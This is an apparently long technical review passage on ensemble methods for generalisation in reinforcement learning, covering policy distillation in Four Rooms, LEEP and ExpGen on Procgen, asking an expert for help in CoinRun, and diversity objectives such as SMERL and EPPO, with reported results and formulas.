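Four Rooms is a grid world in which the agent turns left, turns right or moves forward. The levels differ in the positions of the doorways and the goal, and in the agent's starting position and direction. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its average return is the share of episodes in which it succeeds. The environment has walls, discrete actions and no obvious symmetry between training and test levels, so it violates most of the theorem's assumptions.

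The teacher trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps with PPO and a method called Explore-Go. At the start of each episode, Explore-Go uses a separate exploration policy that ignores rewards to move the agent for a random number of steps. The teacher then takes over and learns from that point on. Its return was 0.74 on 200 new levels, compared with 0.92 in training.

Weltevrede and colleagues used this teacher to build three datasets of 500,000 states each. They distilled some students on the teacher's full set of action probabilities and trained others by behavioural cloning.

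| Dataset | States it contains | Action that cloning copies |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The teacher's own episodes from the usual starts | The teacher's |
| Explore-Go | The teacher's episodes after 0 to 49 exploratory steps | The teacher's |
| Mixed | Half from the teacher, half from the exploration policy | That of whichever policy was acting |

On every dataset, an ensemble of ten distilled students did better in the new levels than a single student. Students trained on the two more varied datasets also did better than those trained on the teacher's own episodes. On one dataset, a single student had a test return of 0.72, slightly below the teacher's 0.74, while the ensemble reached 0.84. The standard deviations over 20 runs were 0.04 or less, so chance can't plausibly explain the ensemble's gain of 0.12 over the single student.

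The ensemble trained on Explore-Go data also generalised significantly better than the teacher. This is the fairest test of the two recommendations together, because the data came only from levels that the teacher had already trained on. Building the dataset took about a million additional environment steps, including exploratory steps that the researchers discarded. This is about 12 per cent of the steps used to train the teacher.

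The gain from 0.72 to 0.84 is too large to come from one unusually good student. If the students' scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of ten would typically reach only about 0.78. The ensemble therefore probably beat all its members, unlike the taxi vote, which never beat the best of its five. In some states, the students' averaged probabilities must have put most of the weight on the right action even though several students would have chosen a wrong one.

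### The same states with worse labels

Behavioural cloning also benefited from both recommendations. Ten clones trained on Explore-Go data generalised significantly better than a single clone trained on the teacher's own episodes. But cloning did considerably worse on the mixed dataset, even though distillation on the same states worked well.

Distillation and cloning differ in the actions they use as labels. When the exploration policy wandered into a corner, distillation trained the student on what the teacher would do there, whereas cloning trained it to copy the exploration policy. That policy never tries to reach the goal and earns no reward, so half of the examples in the mixed dataset show poor behaviour. Training on varied states helps only if those states are labelled with good actions.

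This problem did not show up in the training returns. Ensembles of ten had a training return of 0.91 or 0.92 with every dataset and both methods, but their test returns ranged from 0.20 to 0.84. The lowest test return was from ten clones on a dataset where a single clone scored 0.15, so averaging added only 0.05.

Clones also overfitted much sooner. Their best settings used one or two passes through the data, compared with 50 to 100 for distilled students. A recorded action is a single sample from a stochastic policy, so a clone trained on it for too long may memorise sampling noise that the teacher's probabilities don't contain.

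Weltevrede and colleagues found that distilling probabilities worked significantly better than the alternatives they tried. They attribute this to the probabilities sharing a common scale, which matters when the students' outputs are averaged. If one student could give an action a score of 50 while the others gave scores near 1, that student would dominate the average. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so no student can outweigh the others this way.

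### Why a copy can differ from its teacher at all

Earlier research gives reasons to expect even a single student to generalise differently from its teacher. Weltevrede and colleagues discuss two of them.

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) argued that changing targets during reinforcement learning can do lasting damage to generalisation. An agent's data and its estimates of future reward change as it improves, so the network spends part of its training fitting targets that later turn out to be wrong. To avoid this damage, they distilled the agent into a fresh network at intervals during training. The fresh network learns from the current policy and never has to fit the outdated targets.

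Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) studied the temporal-difference loss, which trains an agent to make its estimate of future reward in one state agree with its estimate in the next. They showed that this loss makes the estimates less smooth, so similar states can receive quite different values. Distillation after training doesn't use this loss and instead trains the student on fixed targets. Lyle and colleagues also found that a student sometimes generalises better than its teacher, and attributed this partly to the fixed targets.

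Both accounts concern the benefit of a fresh start, so they can't explain why ten students outperformed one, since every student started afresh. In the Four Rooms case where a single student's return was 0.72, the student did no better than the teacher despite its fresh start. That teacher had already trained from unusually varied starting states, which may have left less damage for distillation to repair.

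The experiments don't separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of extra capacity, because they include no single wider student like the one Abe and colleagues used as a control for image classifiers.

### The cost, and whether one network could replace ten

Distilling an ensemble takes far less experience than training one from scratch. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, the Four Rooms teacher took about two hours to train and each student about ten minutes. A teacher and ten students therefore take about 3 hours and 40 minutes and 9 million environment steps in total, while ten separately trained agents would need 20 hours and 80 million steps. Separately trained agents would also learn from different experience, which might make their errors more varied, but Weltevrede and colleagues didn't test such an ensemble.

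Despite this saving, the ensemble still takes more computation than the teacher alone. Ten students add more than 80 per cent to the training time, and 100 students would add almost 17 hours. The ensemble must also run all its networks for every decision, so ten students need roughly ten times the memory and computation of the teacher.

Distilling the ensemble's average output into one network would avoid having to run every student. On the recorded states, however, the students already agree with the teacher, so their average is almost the same as the teacher's output. A new network trained on this average in those states would probably generalise like the other students. To gain the ensemble's advantage, it would have to learn from states on which the students disagree, such as those in additional levels. The ensemble could label these states, so the new network would not need rewards or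 a teacher there.

*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to estimate an ensemble's uncertainty, measured by how much its members would disagree. A related thesis, *Efficient uncertainty quantification in deep reinforcement learning* (2026), derives the method from the same theory of infinitely wide networks that underlies the bound for distilled students. The model's estimates can indicate that a state is unfamiliar, but the model doesn't provide the averaged action that helped in Four Rooms.

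In mutual distillation, the copying happens during training, with several policies learning from one another as they learn the task. *Representation Convergence* (2025) reports that this makes policies less sensitive to irrelevant features of an image, and proves that such robustness improves generalisation. If each policy improves enough, an agent could run just one of them after training. But the policies may also come to share mistakes, and an ensemble of them would then correct fewer.

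## What should an agent do when the members of its ensemble disagree?

When the members of its ensemble disagree, an agent should try different actions in turn, or explore, if a wrong action would do little harm. If a mistake could do lasting damage, it should stop or ask for help. Voting or averaging doesn't allow the agent to choose between these responses, because it combines the members' outputs into one action whether or not they agree. In one set of computer-generated mazes, an agent that explored whenever its members disagreed solved 83 per cent of new levels, compared with 56 per cent for a single policy. But disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that all the members make.

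### Guessing again

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) makes the theoretical case for trying alternatives. In its main example, an agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. The agent loses 1 point for each wrong label and then guesses again at the same picture. The episode ends when it gives the right label or has made 20 guesses.

Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture is 60 per cent likely to show a shirt and 40 per cent likely to show a coat.

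| Strategy | Chance of never finding the label | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 40% | 8 |
| "Shirt" or "coat" at random each time | Almost 0 | 1 |
| "Shirt" first, then "coat" | 0 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training produces the first strategy. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with DQN on 10,000 pictures, and when shown a new picture, it gave the same label at every attempt. An agent can learn the right label for every training picture, so it gains nothing in training from having a second guess. Two modified agents performed as well as the DQN agent in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

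An agent without memory can't keep track of the labels it has tried. Its best policy is to choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's likelihood, so here it should choose "shirt" 55 per cent of the time.

Ghosh and colleagues call the general problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable MDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state. In the clothing task, the agent sees the whole picture, but limited training leaves it uncertain which label goes with which picture. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data about the environment would remove it.

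The epistemic POMDP treats the environment itself as the hidden part of the state. At the start of each episode, chance selects one MDP $M$ from $P(M\mid D)$, the probability of each possible environment given the training data $D$. The agent acts in $M$ until the episode ends, and sees the ordinary state but not which $M$ it is in. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its average return over the possible environments,

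$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected return in $M$. If the assumptions behind $P(M\mid D)$ are right, this is exactly the return to expect in the test. The policy that maximizes it generally needs memory, because each failed attempt rules out some of the possible environments.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found what may be the same failure in video games. Keshari trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games and tested them both by sampling each action from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. On new levels of Miner, the agents scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. An agent that always takes the most probable action may repeat a failing path indefinitely, although Keshari did not isolate the cause.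 In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action worked better, scoring 25.79 against 22.89 for sampling.

Randomness helps only in states where the right action is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a tree of left–right choices in which the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. The best policy without memory picks a side at random and then sticks to it, so half of its attempts succeed. If the tree has 20 choices and the policy also has a 10 per cent chance of turning the wrong way at each of the last 19, about 7 per cent of attempts succeed. An ensemble could help if its members disagree at the first choice and agree at the others.

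Sometimes the best action is one that no member would take. Suppose environments A and B are equally likely. One action earns 1 point in A and loses 2 in B, a second does the reverse, and waiting earns nothing in either. A policy trained in A takes the first action, and a policy trained in B takes the second. Both actions lose half a point on average, so waiting is the best single decision. But a permissive policy built from the two policies would exclude waiting.

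### Linking the policies during training

LEEP, the method that Ghosh and colleagues built on this theory, uses four policies. Each trains on its own sample of the 200 training levels, drawn with replacement, so a sample contains some levels more than once and omits others. The four samples stand in for four draws from $P(M\mid D)$. Policy $\pi_i$ trains with PPO to minimize

$$L_i=L_i^{\text{PPO}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right].$$

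- $L_i^{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's usual loss, which pushes the policy towards actions that earn more reward.
- $\bar\pi$ is the combined policy.
- $\text{KL}$ is the KL divergence between the action probabilities of $\pi_i$ and $\bar\pi$, which is zero when they are the same.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the states $s$ that $\pi_i$ visits in $M_i$, its own sample of levels.
- $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, which Ghosh and colleagues set to 1.

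The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any member gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_j\pi_j(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_j\pi_j(a'\mid s)}.$$

Suppose three members go right with probability 0.98 and the fourth goes left with probability 0.98. An agent that follows the majority vote always goes right, and one that averages the members' probabilities goes left 26 per cent of the time. With LEEP, the agent goes left half the time, so it soon tries the left path if the right one is a dead end.

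LEEP does not guarantee that its members are equivalent policies. They train on different levels, so they may earn different returns on the full set of 200, and the penalty reduces their differences only in states they visit during training.

A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues guarantees that a loss similar to LEEP's yields the best policy for the sampled environments if $\alpha$ is large enough. With rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and four ensemble members, the theorem requires an $\alpha$ of at least about 3,500. PPO's loss is on a different scale, so this threshold isn't directly comparable with the $\alpha$ of 1 they used, but the guarantee doesn't cover LEEP as they ran it.

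*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) reports scores on new levels after 25 million training steps. LEEP's four members together used as many steps as PPO's single policy.

| Game | PPO | LEEP without the penalty | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.78 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 3.30 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 3.89 | 1.57 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 0.65 | 1.69 |

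LEEP's average score in Maze implies that it solved about 65 per cent of the new mazes, because each level of Maze or Heist gives either 10 points or none. Without the penalty, it kept roughly half of its gain in these two games. In BigFish and Dodgeball, four policies trained without the penalty did much worse than a single policy, perhaps because each had only a quarter of the experience. Ghosh and colleagues had also reported a clear gain for LEEP on Dodgeball, but Rahme found none at this point in training.

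The rule for combining the members also mattered. When Ghosh and colleagues averaged the members' probabilities instead of taking the maximum, performance on new mazes fell.

Memory alone didn't help. Rahme gave a single PPO policy a recurrent network that could identify the current training level with over 99 per cent accuracy, but the agent still scored only 5.25 on new mazes. An agent that recognizes every training level gets no practice in ruling out alternatives.

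### Exploring until the members agree

LEEP tries alternatives by drawing actions at random, which is a slow way to search a maze because many of the steps cancel out. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) introduced ExpGen, which adds a policy trained specifically to explore.

The exploration policy receives no reward for reaching the goal. At each step $t$ it earns

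$$r(s_t)=\ln\lVert s_t-s_t^{NN}\rVert,$$

where $s_t$ is a shrunken version of the current image and $s_t^{NN}$ is the second most similar image from earlier in the episode. The more the current image differs from what came before, the higher the reward. In Maze, the policy learned to visit every reachable part of the level and to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode and cuts off further reward.

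This behaviour carried over well to new levels. On Maze, the exploration policy's score was 1.7 per cent lower on new levels than in training, compared with 38.8 per cent for a policy trained to reach the goal. A later search over settings gave larger gaps for the exploration policy, between about 8 and 20 per cent. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a network can memorize a route to a reward more easily than varied exploration.

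ExpGen also uses ten policies that PPO trains to earn the game's own reward. They have no linking penalty and no separate samples of levels, so they are closer to equal-return policies than LEEP's members are. At test time the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Each of the ten policies draws an action.
2. If at least $k$ of them choose the same action, the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise the exploration policy takes over for a random number of steps, about two on average.
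4. The ten policies then draw again from the new state.

Exploring for a random number of steps prevents the agent from going back and forth between two states, leaving the first by exploring and then following the ensemble straight back. The threshold $k$ also affects whether the agent gets stuck in a loop. In the three-state loop described earlier, two of the three members vote to continue in every state, so the agent circles forever if two votes are enough but starts to explore if all three must agree.

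Zisselman and colleagues compared the methods on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps. The table gives the mean scores on new levels for some of them.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | Votes needed ($k$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 6 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 8 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 4 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 2 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 2 |
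| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1 |

The gains on Maze and Heist are far larger than the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.5 or less. They are also large compared with trivial play. An agent trained without seeing the screen scores about 5 on Maze and 3.5 on Heist. PPO scores barely higher than this agent on Maze and lower on Heist. Keshari found that random actions solve about 32 per cent of new Heist levels. In the same tests, PPO solved 69 per cent of the training levels after 25 million steps but only 30 per cent of the new ones.

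ExpGen did worse than PPO on Plunder and no better on Leaper, where the scores varied widely between runs. ExpGen's mean score on Leaper was also lower than LEEP's, although Zisselman and colleagues write that ExpGen substantially outperforms LEEP on all games. LEEP scored very low on Miner, but it scored only 1.9 even on the training levels, where PPO scored 11.3, so its low score isn't a failure to generalize.

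In some games the difficulty is recognizing objects whose appearance changes, and exploration doesn't help. IDAAC, a method that trains policies to ignore irrelevant features, scored 23.3 on Plunder and 7.7 on Leaper. When Zisselman and colleagues built ExpGen from IDAAC policies, it scored almost the same, 23.6 and 7.6. But on Maze, ExpGen with IDAAC scored 7.8, compared with 5.6 for IDAAC alone.

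The comparison gives ExpGen some advantages. Its ten policies and exploration policy would need 275 million steps if each trained for the full 25 million. More training does little for a single policy, though, since PPO scored only 5.8 on new mazes after 50 million steps. Zisselman and colleagues also chose $k$ separately for each game and reported test scores from their search on Maze, so ExpGen's numbers may be slightly too high.

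### How much comes from the ensemble?

Replacing the exploration policy with random actions lowered ExpGen's score on new mazes from 8.2 to 6.2, while a single PPO policy scored 5.6. By this test, the ensemble with random actions accounts for 0.6 points of the 2.6-point gain over PPO, and trained exploration accounts for the other 2.0.

The size of the ensemble hardly mattered. An ensemble of four networks scored 8.0 on Maze, and one of ten scored 8.2. The ensemble seems to serve mainly as a signal for when to explore, and four networks provide that signal almost as well as ten.

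Zisselman and colleagues also tried replacing the ensemble with a single policy trained on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the exploration reward. At the best setting, this policy did better than PPO on new mazes but worse than ExpGen.

With a threshold of one vote ($k=1$), every action has enough votes and the exploration policy never runs, so the results give some idea of what the ensemble does on its own. Zisselman and colleagues used this setting in five games. The ensemble scored higher than PPO on StarPilot (31.0 against 24.9), within 0.3 of PPO on FruitBot, BossFight and CoinRun, and lower on Leaper (4.0 against 4.9). Differences in implementation may explain part of the StarPilot gain, because the comparison uses published scores for some of the earlier methods.

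The experiments lack one important control, an agent that switches from a single policy to the exploration policy at random moments. If this agent also scored about 8 on Maze, the ensemble would be unnecessary there.

### When a wrong step can't be undone

Trying alternatives works in Maze because a wrong turn costs only time. The corridor grid described earlier has the same property. From L1, policy A goes up and reaches the goal, while policy B goes right into the dead end. If the agent follows one of them for the whole episode, chosen at random, it succeeds half the time. If it chooses again at every move, it can step right, come back and still reach the goal within ten moves. Its chance of success rises to

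$$\frac12+\frac18+\frac1{16}\approx0.69.$$

If L2 were a pit, the agent could not recover from a first step to the right, and choosing a policy again at every move would be no better than following one policy throughout. The agent would need to ask someone who knows the grid only once, because the answer "up" takes it into the corridor, where A and B agree all the way to the goal.

Suppose again that one of two actions is right, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and that a wrong attempt carries a penalty of $c$. Trying the likelier action first carries an average penalty of $0.4c$, so the agent should ask which action is right if the penalty for asking is smaller than that.

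Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge that exploration at test time is risky where a wrong action can be disastrous. They suggest adding a second ensemble that estimates how much worse each action is than the policy's usual behaviour, so that the agent can avoid actions that its members agree are bad. This protects the agent only from dangers that the second ensemble has learned to recognize.

The exploration policy already has some incentive to avoid fatal mistakes in Procgen, because death ends the episode and its rewards, but it has no such incentive to avoid damage that lets the episode continue, such as knocking over a vase.

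### Asking an expert

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested an agent that could ask an expert for help in the version of CoinRun with a randomly placed coin. Both were PPO agents, but the learner had trained with the coin always at the far right and the expert with the coin in random places. Whenever the learner asked for help, the expert chose the action.

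The agent was a single policy, so Trinh and colleagues measured its uncertainty from its own action probabilities. In one version, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. They set the thresholds using values seen in training, for example so that the agent asked at about 20 per cent of steps. They tested five such measures on 1,000 levels each, and with every measure the agent reached the coin more often than it did alone.

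However, the agent asked for help too late, mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin had always been in training, and rarely when it passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the help then came before the mistake. Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, a network that scores how unusual an input is, which did better than the five measures but only about as well as asking at random.

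To find out how much better a rule for asking for help could be, they trained two directly on the shifted game. The first received the screen image and asked for help at 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received the learner's internal features and asked at 6.1 per cent of steps when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay.

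Trinh and colleagues conclude that the learner's features don't represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that the coin still slightly influenced their agents. But if the features contain little information about the coin, a measure based on them can't reliably show that the coin has moved.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the problem by letting the agent also decide when to take back control and by penalising it for using the expert. Each step under the expert's control reduces the agent's reward by $\alpha\bar R$, where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0.4$, an agent that leaves everything to the expert keeps about 60 per cent of the expert's return, and at $\alpha=1$ it keeps nothing.

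Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all performed much worse than a rule trained with access to the expert and the test environment.

The agent has no access to the expert during training, so choosing among candidate rules is a separate problem. Danesh and colleagues solved it by simulating the interaction in the training environment. The trained agent acts as the expert, and a weaker agent, trained on fewer tasks, acts as the learner. To make the weaker agent realistic, they need to know roughly how badly the trained agent will perform at test time.

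### Agreement on the wrong action

Disagreement is a more reliable sign of distribution shift in some ensembles than in others. If the members take the same action in every state they reach in training, any disagreement means that the agent, or the input to its networks, has left those states. But equal-return policies can also disagree in states they reach in training. In the corridor grid, for example, policies A and C choose different actions at M1, and both actions are correct.

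Procgen adds another source of false alarms. It offers 15 actions in every game, but Keshari found that only 4 to 11 of them have distinct effects. ExpGen compares the actions themselves, so its members can appear to disagree when their choices would have the same effect.

Agreement doesn't show that the members are right. When a crate blocks the corridor at M3, policies A and B both keep pushing against it. They agree, so an agent that waits for disagreement never explores or asks for help. The same would happen in CoinRun if every member had learned to run to the end of the level.

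Shared errors make even unanimous decisions much less reliable. Suppose, as before, that five members each err with probability 0.86 in the hardest 5 per cent of states and 0.06 in the rest, and that every state offers two actions. All five choose the wrong action in 47 per cent of the hard states. Across all states, about 3.3 per cent of unanimous decisions are wrong. If the errors were independent, with the same average rate of 10 per cent, only about 0.002 per cent would be wrong.

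An ensemble's members can also agree because none of them encountered a rare disaster in training. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every possible environment and still do worse on average than random actions. For example, suppose an action earns 1 point in environments with a total probability of 99 per cent and loses 199 points in the rest, while waiting earns nothing. Taking the action loses 1 point on average. If four members each train in one environment drawn from this distribution, there is a 96 per cent chance that all four learn to take the action. The ensemble would need 299 members to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one learns to wait.

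## Does training policies to differ make an ensemble more robust?

Training policies to differ can make an ensemble more robust, mainly when the agent can try each policy in the changed environment and keep the one that works. When the agent instead combines the policies by voting or averaging, the published gains are small.

Policies that differ only in their seed may all take the same route and fail together when something blocks it. A diversity objective is a reward or penalty used during training that pushes policies to differ. It is hard to do this without making the policies worse at the task.

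### A bonus for being recognizable

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, introduced a method called SMERL, which pays for diversity only when a policy already does the task well. It trains one network that receives the state and a number $z$ from 1 to 5. The number stays the same throughout an episode, so each value of $z$ defines a separate policy. At each step, the policy earns

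$$r(s,a)+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}\left[R\geq R^*-\varepsilon\right]\left(\ln q(z\mid s)-\ln p(z)\right).$$

- $r(s,a)$ is the task's ordinary reward.
- $q(z\mid s)$ comes from another network, the discriminator, which learns to identify $z$ from the states the agent visits.
- $p(z)$ is the chance of identifying $z$ by guessing, here one in five.
- $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the return $R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return $R^*$, and 0 otherwise.
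- $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus.

The bracket equals $\ln 5\approx1.61$ if $z$ can be inferred from the state with certainty, and zero if the state carries no information about $z$. A policy that moves in a distinctive direction but fails the task gets no bonus, because its return is too low. Kumar and colleagues set $R^*$ to the return of an ordinary agent trained beforehand.

In an open arena with a goal in the opposite corner, SMERL learned six policies that took distinct paths. Without the bonus, nearly all paths were straight.

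### Which changes the theory covers

Kumar and colleagues define the set of changed environments that SMERL should handle. A changed environment belongs to the set if its best policy meets two conditions:

- It earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the training environment.
- It produces the same trajectories, with the same probabilities, in both environments.

In the corridor grid, the set includes a crate at M3. The best response is policy C's route through the upper row, which earns the full point in training and never touches the crate. The set also includes the slippery floor at M1, because policy C leaves M1 by going up. The theory allows only the dynamics and rewards to change, so it doesn't cover an episode that starts at L1.

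Kumar and colleagues also prove that every deterministic policy within the margin is the best policy for some environment in the set. Full protection therefore requires learning all of these policies, and there may be very many. For example, an open grid of 11 × 11 cells has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners. The theory explains why learning several routes should help, but it gives no guarantee for a set of five.

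SMERL's bonus also depends only on states that the agent visits during training. Policies A and B visit the same states, so the discriminator can't distinguish them, and the bonus doesn't reward their difference in the lower row.

The same limit applies to a newer method by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, which can collect thousands of policies. It compares them by their occupancy measures, which give the discounted frequency of each state–action pair:

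$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(S_t=s,A_t=a\mid\pi).$$

A policy's occupancy measure describes only what the policy does in the states it visits, though Hedayatian and Nikolaidis treat it as a complete description. Policies A and B have the same occupancy measure, so keeping both adds no diversity as AutoQD measures it.

Diversity objectives of this kind therefore produce equal-return policies that take different routes. They don't directly encourage behaviourally identical policies to react differently once something pushes them off their shared route.

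### One trial for each policy

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots. A two-legged "half-cheetah" had to reach a goal, and a walker and a hopper had to move at a target speed. The researchers then added an obstacle, pushed a joint for a few steps, or temporarily switched off some of the motors. They ran each of the five policies for one episode in the changed environment, kept the one with the highest return, and measured its average return over five more episodes.

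This procedure uses rewards from the shifted environment, which a vote doesn't need. SMERL's results are therefore not zero-shot, and one can't compare them directly with those of a voting ensemble. The agent must also be able to observe its return in the new environment and survive a few failures there. (ExpGen also tries things out in a new level, but it doesn't need to see any rewards to decide what to do next.)

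The extra information changes the outcome in the corridor with the crate. When A, B and C vote, two of the three go right at M1, so the ensemble walks into the crate. An agent that tries each policy once finds that C works.

More generally, selection needs one good policy, while a vote usually needs several. If each of five policies succeeds in 30 per cent of changed environments, independently of the others, at least one succeeds in 83 per cent of them, but a majority succeeds in only 16 per cent.

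The next table shows the returns that five SMERL policies from one training run earned when a force pushed the half-cheetah. Returns closer to zero are better, and a half-cheetah that never left the start would score about −1,500.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 | −91 |
| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | −84 | −92 |
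| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 | −528 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 | −709 |
| 700 | −1,047 | −952 | −770 | −1,759 | −914 | −1,088 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 | −1,292 |

Policy 3 was the worst in training but the best at forces of 500 and 700. A researcher who chose by training return would have picked policy 5, which scored −424 at a force of 300, compared with −223 for policy 1. At a force of 900, all five policies did so badly that the choice hardly mattered.

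Policy 3's low training return also shows that a policy can fall below the margin and stay in the set, losing only the bonus. The five policies therefore do not all have equal returns.

SMERL was at least as robust as a single policy trained with SAC, the algorithm it builds on, across all three robots and all three kinds of change. It was also at least as robust as five SAC policies trained without the bonus and selected in the same way. Those five beat the single policy in every test except the half-cheetah with an obstacle, so part of SMERL's advantage comes from having several policies to try.

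Adding the bonus regardless of return usually gave similar or worse results, although it did better when the walker's motors failed. Each result is an average over only three training runs. Kumar and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ by testing the half-cheetah with an obstacle, so the obstacle was not an entirely new test of the method.

The five SAC policies are a weak control. They share one network, and nothing in their training makes $z$ affect their behaviour, so they may have been almost the same policy. Training five separate networks with different seeds would have better tested whether a diversity objective adds anything to ordinary retraining.

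### Four policies planning one delivery route

*Ensemble-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Routing Problems under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) combines four sub-policies without a trial period. The task is to plan short routes that visit every customer, and the shift is a change in how the customers are spread over the map. The sub-policies share an encoder, which processes the map, and each has its own decoder, which gives a probability for every possible next customer. The ensemble averages these probabilities.

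Jiang and colleagues used three devices to keep the decoders apart:

- **Bootstrapping with random initialization.** Each decoder starts from its own random weights. For every route sampled in training, a random draw decides whether a given decoder learns from it.
- **Unequal sizes.** A term in the training objective rewards inequality among the sizes of the decoders' weight vectors. It uses the Theil index, $\frac1M\sum_m\frac{x_m}{\mu}\ln\frac{x_m}{\mu}$, which economists use to measure inequality. Here $M$ is the number of decoders, $x_m$ is the length of decoder $m$'s weight vector and $\mu$ is the average length.
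- **Distance from the average.** Another term, $\sum_m\lVert\bar\theta-\theta_m\rVert^2$, rewards decoders whose weights $\theta_m$ lie far from the average weights $\bar\theta$.

The last two devices act on weights, which are only loosely related to behaviour. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector but not its outputs, so two decoders can have weights that are far apart and still choose the same customers. The Theil index can also be zero for decoders that behave differently, if their weight vectors have the same norm.

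Jiang and colleagues measured how much each device contributed using 10,000 problems, each with 100 customers and vehicles of limited capacity, drawn from five new location patterns. The table shows how much longer the planned routes were than those of a strong conventional solver.

| Method | Average excess length |
|---|---|
| One policy | 2.423% |
| Four plain copies | 2.311% |
| Full ensemble | 2.055% |
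| Without bootstrapping and random initialization | 2.201% |
| Without the Theil term | 2.090% |
| Without the distance term | 2.118% |

Using four plain copies instead of one policy reduced the excess by 0.11 percentage points, and the diversity methods reduced it by another 0.26. Bootstrapping with random initialization mattered more than either term that acts on the weights. The total gain is small in practice, with the average route about 0.4 per cent shorter. On problems with 50 customers, the full ensemble had an excess of 0.7 to 0.9 per cent, against 1.3 to 1.4 per cent for one policy.

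The smaller differences may not be reliable, because Jiang and colleagues used the test sets to set the weights of the two terms and don't report how much the results vary between training runs. The shift was also fairly mild, since the policies had already trained on many uneven maps, each made by applying three random distortions to a uniform one.

In route planning, unlike most control tasks, a planner can calculate the length of a route before any vehicle leaves. The ensemble builds routes from every starting customer on eight rotated versions of the map, which gives 800 candidates for 100 customers, and keeps the shortest. All the candidates come from the averaged policy. Jiang and colleagues don't report how this compares with letting each sub-policy plan its own routes and keeping the best, as SMERL does with whole policies.

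### Different actions in a changing market

The diversity term in Yang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Applicable Reinforcement Learning*, acts directly on the policies' actions. Their method, EPPO, trains $K$ policies together and averages their probabilities. It minimizes the sum of three parts: a PPO loss for each member, a PPO loss for the averaged policy, and the overlap between members,

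$$L_d=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\sum_a\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\pi_j(a\mid s).$$

The overlap is the probability that two randomly chosen members choose the same action. If two members each go right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, their overlap is 0.82. If one of them swaps those probabilities, the overlap falls to 0.18. But two members that choose uniformly at random among six actions have an overlap of 0.17, so training can also reduce the term by making the members' actions more random.

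Yang and colleagues tested EPPO on a financial task in which the agent must buy or sell a given amount of a stock. They trained it on a year of market data, chose a policy using the next two months and tested it on the following six. The table shows the price advantage over a strategy that splits the order into equal parts, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | March–August 2019 | September 2019–February 2020 |
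|---|---|---|
| One PPO policy | 7.43 | 5.30 |
| Four separately trained policies, majority vote | 7.47 | 6.03 |
| Four separately trained policies, average | 7.87 | 5.98 |
| EPPO without the diversity term | 8.38 | 6.21 |
| EPPO without the loss for the averaged policy | 6.38 | 5.51 |
| EPPO | 8.82 | 6.31 |

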